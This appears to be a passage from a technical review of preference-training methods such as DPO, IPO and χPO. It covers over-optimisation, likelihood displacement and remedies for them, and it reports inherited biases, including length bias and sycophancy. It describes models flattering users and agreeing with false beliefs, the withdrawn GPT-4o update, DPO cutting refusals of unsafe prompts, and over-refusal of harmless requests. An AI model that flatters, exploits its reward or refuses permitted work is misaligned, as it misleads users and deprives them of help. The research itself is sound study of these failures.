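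With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy increased. In runs with a small beta, which constrains the policy only loosely, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the data, or 23,000 comparisons, then fell while the KL divergence kept rising.

IPO over-optimised the least, while DPO and SLiC behaved much like each other. IPO's loss stops widening a pair's margin once the margin reaches a fixed target, and at the same beta it ended with a lower KL divergence than the other two. Part of this advantage may come from comparing the losses at equal beta, since Tang and colleagues had found that IPO's squared loss needs a smaller beta than most others. But the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

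Model size also affected over-optimisation. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger models, performed worse, and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, d(a − b × ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as this curve. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as d increases, but not this particular formula over a quadratic in d.

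One possible cause was length, because DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long answers in its data. Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of DPO that penalises length on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It had higher length-corrected win rates, but it still over-optimised, and over part of the KL range it did worse than ordinary DPO.

They also measured how well response length alone predicted a model's implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation in weaker models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference policy. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest features in the data when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference policy. That could explain why the smallest model did so badly, but they did not test it directly.

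These experiments relied on one main task, fairly small models and an AI judge. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall shape of the curves is more reliable than any single win rate. DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

The decline also occurs in newer and larger models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. This peak came much later than a quarter of one pass, and it fits the original Zephyr project, where three passes gave the best model. The position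 of the peak evidently depends on the model, the data and the training settings, so developers can't reuse one project's stopping point in another.

### Responses that nobody compared

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that only partly determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the reference policy gives each the same probability. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. DPO's loss is lowest, at 0.69 per comparison, when A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives them 0.1% each and C 99.8%.

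This can happen even when the two labellers agree. Disagreement only gives DPO a definite target margin, which IPO has even with a single label. In either case, the probabilities of A and B can shrink together as long as the ratio between them is right.

A real dataset leaves far more freedom, because each comparison constrains only one difference between two log ratios. A dataset of 92,000 comparisons therefore constrains at most 92,000 differences, and the number of possible responses is vastly larger.

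Two-stage RLHF has some protection, because its policy must sample C to exploit a mistaken reward and incurs a KL penalty for doing so. In a direct method, any probability that A and B lose goes straight to responses that nobody compared.

This argument shows that bad policies can fit the data, but not that training will produce them. To test this, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on an artificial task with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible paths. They fine-tuned it on three demonstrations and then trained it on a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them. The DPO results varied a lot between runs. The researchers deliberately chose the extreme case of a single comparison to exaggerate the effect.

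They also suggest why a small beta makes things worse, using the token-level theory of DPO. In that theory, the value V of a partial response is beta × ln Σ exp(Q / beta), where the sum covers every possible next token, including tokens that never follow that text in the data. Suppose there are eleven possible next tokens, all with a true Q of 0, but the model wrongly gives one of them a Q of 1. With beta at 1, the mistake raises V by 0.15. With beta at 0.1, it raises V by 0.76, because V is then close to the highest Q. A small beta therefore makes the policy more sensitive to an overestimated Q for a token that never appears in that position in the data.

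### Knowing when to stop

The same account explains why the usual training statistics are uninformative. The loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward both describe responses in the dataset, while quality depends on what the policy writes. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more useful. Barla and colleagues also found that stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint available.

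A wide margin between preferred and rejected responses isn't a reliable sign of quality either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other assistants, using a reward model as the judge. The runs with the largest margins were often not the best. With DPO and IPO, very large margins coincided with falling win rates after about 1,000 steps.

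The researchers propose watching two properties of the ten most probable next tokens. One is their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them. Suppose two tokens share all the probability, and the one from the preferred response starts at 0.9. The entropy is then 0.47 bits. It rises to 1 bit as training lowers that token's probability to 0.5, then falls back to 0.47 if the probability drops to 0.1, because the other token now has 0.9. A rise can accompany useful variety, but a fall after a rise is a warning that the model has begun to favour other tokens.

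The other property is the ten tokens' combined probability. If it shrinks, the model more often picks an unlikely token, and its output becomes more random and may switch between languages. Both signals predicted declining performance in these experiments, and measuring them requires no new labels. But entropy can also fall because a model has become more confident in the right token, so the signals work better as a reason to investigate than as a rule for stopping training.

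The more dependable check is to save checkpoints often, starting well before the end of the first pass through the data, and have people or a trusted judge compare the responses from each checkpoint. Measuring the KL divergence on those responses also shows whether the policy is still changing after its quality has stopped improving.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Developers can also try to prevent over-optimisation. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. If a response becomes 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is only 3.0. Their alternative, based on the chi-squared divergence, uses the ratio itself, which is 20.

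An implicit reward fitted to the reference policy's responses may be inaccurate on a new policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies limits how much larger the error can be, so penalising this divergence keeps the new policy to responses on which the reward is still informative.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. It replaces each log ratio in the margin with

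ratio + ln(ratio)

and caps the size of the margin. Consider the earlier DPO example, in which the log ratios were 2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one, with beta at 0.1. DPO's margin is 0.5. The ratios themselves are 7.39 and 0.05, so χPO's margin is 0.1 × (9.39 + 2.95) = 1.23. The policy has to move less far to reach a given margin.

A simplified case from the paper shows the benefit. Suppose a prompt has four replies:

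| Reply | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Ten comparisons have a 12% chance of including neither B nor C. The true and mistaken rewards then fit the data equally well, so training may settle on the mistaken ones. With beta at 0.1, the resulting DPO policy writes C 94% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the untrained reference policy. The χPO policy writes C 26% of the time and A 72%, for an average of 0.36. A larger beta would help DPO, whose average reaches 0.34 with beta near 0.5. But Huang and colleagues show that as the dataset grows and B and C become correspondingly rarer, χPO's average reward approaches that of A, the safe reply, much faster than DPO's does at any beta.

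More generally, they prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy's responses, whereas the number DPO needs depends on coverage of every policy the network could represent, including very bad ones. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the best policy, and that the responses come from the reference policy.

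The researchers tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, in experiments they call preliminary. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Beta | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

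DPO collapsed at the smaller beta, while χPO did not. But their best results differ by less than the margin of error, and χPO also lost over eight points between two and four passes at the larger beta. χPO stays much closer to the reference policy at equal beta, so the table partly compares strong and weak restraint. The main practical benefit of χPO seems to be that poorly chosen settings do less damage.

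### When other models wrote the data

χPO's guarantee lapses when other models wrote the responses, as they did in UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues designed a method called PEPO for this situation. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-like policy on each. To generate text, it uses the lowest probability that any of the policies gives to each option, rescaled so that the total is 1. If two policies give three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the lowest values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. An option that only one policy favours, such as the third, gains little.

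With two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off instead of falling. Using more policies made Zephyr and Mistral worse, since each policy then had less data. At their best checkpoints, PEPO beat the starting Llama model 76.1% of the time and χPO beat it 70.7% of the time. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Adding an SFT term to DPO, another common remedy, gave 69.7% for Llama and 72.4% for Mistral. PEPO's guarantee covers only a finite list of prompts and responses with no shared network parameters, and the method has to run several policies to generate each response.

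Other remedies keep a single policy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares its method, which adjusts the strength of the KL penalty, with DPO at four values of beta on Anthropic's dialogue data, and reports that its method reaches a higher peak.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, build on the finding that direct losses approximate a KL penalty only while the policy stays close to the source of its data. They weight each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' probability ratios, up to a maximum. If the log ratios are 2 and −3, the weight is exp(−1), or 0.37. If both responses become much less likely, with log ratios of −5 and −10, the weight is about 0.0000003, so the pair has almost no further influence. They report less over-optimisation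 than with other penalties, especially at small values of beta. Like χPO, the method assumes that the responses came from the reference policy.

Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses addresses the cause more directly. If the policy starts to favour reply C, it will soon write C, and a labeller can then reject it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that online methods also over-optimise, but lose less quality than methods that train on fixed data. However, the labels usually have to come from a reward model, and its errors can cancel the benefit, as they seem to have done in the *CroCo* experiments.

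## Why can training on a preferred answer make it less likely?

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22, and training lowers them to −23 and −35. The log ratios are then −3 and −13, so with a beta of 0.1 the margin is 1.0. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31, but the policy is about 20 times less likely to produce the preferred response.

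The average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall during training even as the loss improves, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Since probabilities add up to 1, the probability that both responses in a pair lose must go to other responses. This does little harm if those responses reword the preferred answer, but it makes the model worse if they mean the opposite.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

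In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in the simplest case they could construct. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was a single token. After one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of tokens. They repeated this with up to ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training, averaged over the runs.

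| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

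When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. After five steps of training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average.

But these harmful shifts were brief. By step 25, variants of "no" gained the most in OLMo, and "Yes" was no longer among the top three. In Llama, "No" and "Never" were each among the tokens that gained the most in only one of five runs, and only at step 5. The experiment shows that probability can move to the opposite answer, but not that it usually stays there.

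Displacement does not require limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training pairs or an SFT stage, though other researchers had blamed it on these factors. The experiment used one pair of single tokens, and the preferred token also lost probability in models that had skipped SFT. For Llama without SFT, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.94 to 0.10. Displacement also occurred when IPO replaced DPO.

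### Why similar answers fall together

A language model's last layer stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The model computes a token's logit as the dot product of this vector and the hidden representation of the text so far, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results. When the preferred and rejected answers are each a single token, DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also changes the logit of every other token, by an amount that depends on how closely its vector points in that direction.

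Suppose each token's vector has two entries, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). Adding this to the hidden representation lowers the logit of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 4 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, they end with about 0.13, 0.002 and 0.87. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss, but most of the probability is now on "Yes".

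Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. Razin and colleagues proved that when a model trains on one pair of single-token answers, the preferred token's probability can't fall if the hidden representation stays fixed. The fall therefore comes from changes to that representation, which all the tokens share.

With longer responses, the hidden representation at every position matters. The researchers add up the representations that the model uses to predict each token of the preferred response, and call the total S₊ here. S₋ is the same total for the rejected response. Their centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

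CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

where the dots stand for dot products. If S₊ is (2, 1), a rejected response with S₋ at (3, 1) has a score of 7 − 5 = 2, and one with S₋ at (−1, 2) has a score of 0 − 5 = −5. A higher score means that the responses are more similar to the model and predicts a larger fall. The formula simplifies the underlying theory, which gives each pair of positions its own weight. The researchers set all the weights to 1 because about 69% of them were positive on average.

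To test the score, they selected groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of CHES and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of their final hidden representations.

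CHES also depends on response length. Over 99% of the dot products between positions were positive for Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected response usually has a higher score. The researchers corrected for this before using the score to choose training data.

### When safety training reduces refusals

Pairs of similar answers are common when developers continue to train a model that already behaves fairly well. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses to about 435 unsafe prompts, with 15% of the prompts kept for testing. They labelled a refusal as better than a compliant answer, and used a reward model to choose between two refusals or two compliant answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

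One pass of DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts. The training data contained only unsafe prompts, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop. However, the researchers used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, and a lower rate might have reduced refusals less.

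They then compared two repairs. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which is about 18 pairs. The second was to keep every pair and add a supervised term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − lambda × ln policy(preferred)

Pal and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind in their 2024 method DPO-Positive, and several other groups did so around the same time. ORPO and SLiC-HF include a supervised term by design. In the opening example, with lambda at 0.1, the preferred response's fall from −20 to −23 adds 0.30 to the loss, which cancels most of the 0.38 improvement in the DPO loss.

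Both repairs stopped the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though the researchers had tuned lambda for the highest refusal rate. Filtering worked about as well with up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again with more than that.

The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so a developer might get much of the benefit by keeping only such pairs, without computing CHES. Training on human-labelled pairs of this kind did not make models refuse less often, although the learning rate was only a fifth as high.

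### Is a fall always harmful?

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some displacement follows from the SFT stage. If developers fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, the average log-probability of those responses rises before preference training begins. Once that average is at its maximum, any further change must lower it.

Suppose the preferred responses are 60% answer A and 40% answer B, and SFT has matched these proportions exactly. Their average log-probability is −0.67. If preference training moves the policy to 80% A and 20% B, the average falls to −0.78, but the policy has improved if A is the better answer.

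*Unintentional Unalignment* shows that SFT can't be the whole explanation, because preferred responses also become less likely without it. But both accounts can be partly right. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of preferred responses also falls on held-out test pairs. This rules out a quirk of the training examples, but the result would be expected under either account.

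Models often improve despite this displacement. Razin and colleagues point out that direct methods have made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless for that purpose. It can be more harmful for safety, because a small change in wording can separate a refusal from a dangerous answer.

Raising the likelihood of preferred responses doesn't guarantee better output either, and can make it worse, according to the 2025 workshop version of Shi and colleagues' study of likelihood over-optimisation. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, but a slightly lower likelihood made the output more varied and helped the model with new prompts. Too much variety harmed performance.

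Part of the reason may be that likelihood counts every token equally, while a response's first tokens constrain everything after them. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, so that early tokens count for more. This raised DPO's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.9% to 28.4% for a Llama-3 model that had only been through SFT. For Llama-3-Instruct, which had already been tuned further, the same score rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the ArenaHard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

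### Which changes to the loss address the cause?

Displacement requires the preferred and rejected responses to have similar representations, and the loss to allow both probabilities to fall together. Replacing DPO's logistic function with IPO's squared one or SLiC's hinge doesn't change either condition, and the theory behind CHES covers all three. Filtering removes the pairs whose representations are too similar. Adding a supervised term to the loss keeps those pairs but counteracts the fall in the preferred response's probability. Giving the preferred response more weight than the rejected one has a similar effect.

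Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the form of the KL penalty. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of t × ln t over responses sampled from the reference policy. For a single response, t × ln t reaches its minimum of −0.37 when t is 0.37. The average can't be negative, because it also includes the responses that gained probability.

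But the researchers prove that the DPO loss corresponds equally well to an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset and shrinks as they become less likely. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy under this objective gives each response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. Training may not find this policy.

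SquaredPO, a method from Pipano and colleagues, replaces t × ln t with ½ × (ln t)², which is lowest when t is 1. This changes the score in the DPO loss from beta × ln t to beta × (ln t) / t, which drops steeply as a response becomes less likely. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the preferred response's probability doesn't change. SquaredPO reaches a margin of 1 when the rejected response falls to about 17% of its reference probability, while DPO needs it to fall to 0.005%. The loss therefore flattens before the rejected response has fallen far. The score also stops rising once a response reaches 2.7 times its reference probability, so the method does more to prevent falls than to encourage gains. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive benchmark results.

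Other remedies target particular tokens or one response in the pair. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and adds a term that keeps the preferred responses' likelihood nearly steady under DPO. *ACPO* (2026) finds displacement in models that process images as well as text. Its asymmetric constraint makes most of the change in the margin come from the rejected response.

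Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards pairs that still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, uses an ordinary direct loss for clear pairs. For pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and combines the results into an update. ComPO therefore tests for the change developers want instead of inferring it from a margin. Chen and colleagues report higher length-corrected win rates than existing direct methods, and changes in likelihood consistent with less displacement.

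In September 2026, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, proposed a loss with two parts:

loss = −ln σ(ln policy(preferred) − ln policy(rejected) + tau) + lambda × [R(preferred) + R(rejected)]

R(y) = ln cosh(½ × ln [policy(y) / reference(y)])

The first part compares the policy's own probabilities, without the reference policy. With tau at 1, a pair whose preferred response has a log-probability of −20 and whose other response has −22 gets a weight of only 0.05, because the policy already favours the preferred response. If the log-probabilities are −30 and −20 instead, the weight is nearly 1. DPO would start both pairs with the same weight. The second part is zero when the policy matches the reference policy, and it pulls the probabilities of both responses back if they drift in either direction. Suan counteracts displacement, but it doesn't remove the effect of similar representations,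 because it still raises one response and lowers the other in the same way as DPO.

The researchers trained eight models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on safety comparisons, and the table shows the average results. Attack success is the percentage of harmful HarmBench prompts that produced an unsafe answer, and over-refusal is the percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused. An AI judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5 on ArenaHard. SafeDPO is a variant of DPO that also uses labels for whether each response is safe.

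| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6 | 1.9 | 3.72 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 31.7 | 3.36 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 4.0 | 3.55 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 20.6 | 2.01 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 4.0 | 3.88 |

Models trained with Suan refused far fewer harmless requests than those trained with DPO, but harmful prompts succeeded against them more than twice as often. A developer who cares mainly about attacks might still choose DPO. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings and used published defaults for the other methods. When they varied the penalty weight on Llama-3.1, though, models trained with Suan were still more helpful than those trained with DPO or SafeDPO and refused fewer harmless requests.

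The study tracked the likelihood of preferred responses only for Gemma-2, where it fell markedly with DPO and SafeDPO but not with Suan. DPO made models refuse too much in this study, but too little in the experiment on unsafe prompts. The training pairs probably explain the difference, since this study's pairs were built to contrast safe answers with unsafe ones. The fall in likelihood alone therefore doesn't show which way a model's behaviour will change. It is also unclear whether preventing the fall reduced over-refusal, because the study did not compare Suan with adding a supervised term or filtering the data.

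## Which flaws in human judgement does preference training pass on?

A policy can learn people's preferences perfectly and still behave badly, because people sometimes choose an answer that they would reject on reflection. They may be in a hurry, enjoy flattery or miss an error. This problem differs from over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits mistakes about what people prefer. More comparisons from the same people can correct a reward model's mistakes about their choices, but won't correct the flaws in those choices.

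Training can also turn a slight preference among labellers into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a flattering reply and a frank one start out equally likely, and labellers pick the flattering one 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is 0.24. With beta at 0.1, the best policy gives the flattering reply 92% of the time. The reward model and the optimisation have both worked as intended, and the same labellers would prefer the new policy to the old one. Detecting the problem requires a different standard, such as a check of the facts or the labellers' own later opinion.

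### Longer answers

Labellers slightly favour long answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Policies trained on these data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. This increase is far larger than the labellers' preference would explain, so the problem is partly inherited and partly caused by over-optimisation.

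Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions labelled by votes on a website) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated labels). They grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group, so that a shift to longer answers couldn't explain any gain within a group.

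They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 117 tokens earned 0.75 out of 1. AI judges that imitate human choices then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
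| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack's answers were already near the length limit, so they could not get much longer.

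The last row of the table is evidence that the judges did not simply count words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won more often than it lost. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, its win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful, but a learned reward that performs barely better than a word count reflects little about what people want beyond length.

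Controlling length during PPO often made answers worse or stopped training from working. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens with almost no loss of quality. But on RLCD, three of the four methods tried lost to ordinary PPO in 56–59% of comparisons, and with the fourth, which left overlong answers out of training, the reward failed to improve. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward also kept the reward from improving on the other two datasets. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the reward model's preference for long answers, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to the reward model's training cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

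For DPO, Park and colleagues subtract alpha times the number of tokens from the reward and repeat the usual derivation. The result is one extra term:

new margin = DPO margin + alpha × (length of preferred − length of rejected)

Suppose alpha is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer. The term adds 0.5 to the margin, so the pair starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5. The policy learns less from this pair because length already explains part of the labeller's choice. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

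The researchers tested the penalty on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to compare its answers with the preferred ones in the data. At the same beta, the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. It is fairer to compare policies whose answers are equally long, and in that comparison the penalised version's win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and close to 15% on summaries. Ordinary DPO needed a large beta to keep its answers that short, which also limited what it could learn. The penalty therefore seems to do little harm in DPO, although Rafailov and colleagues later found that it doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a related method that shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

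### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, for Llama 2.

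To test whether labels encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but that is as large as the preference in the example of the flattering reply.

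"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, since a reward model had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates.

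Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

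On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

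The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward.

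This is the clearest public case of a developer being misled by user approval, but it doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

### Where does sycophancy come from?

Optimising against a reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning, but best-of-n selection with the same reward model made another model less likely to do so. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition that may explain such mixed results.

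Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference policy agrees with it with probability p. Let M(agree) be the average of exp(reward / beta) over its agreeing replies, and M(correct) the same average over its corrections. The best policy's probability of agreeing is

p × M(agree) / [p × M(agree) + (1 − p) × M(correct)]

Agreement therefore increases whenever M(agree) is larger than M(correct). If beta is large, the group with the higher average reward has the larger M. As beta gets smaller, the highest rewards in each group matter more. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and every correction has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and with beta at 2, agreement falls to 45%. With beta at 0.5, it rises to 85% because the few agreeing replies with a reward of 3 count for much more.

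For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The overall change in a model's sycophancy can therefore depend on the mix of prompts.

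Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models in two situations. The versions ranged from before any fine-tuning to the final release.

In one experiment, the prompt contained a claim about the answer. Every base model (one without fine-tuning) gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Fine-tuning changed the size of such differences but almost never their direction, so deferring to a claim in the prompt seems to come from pretraining.

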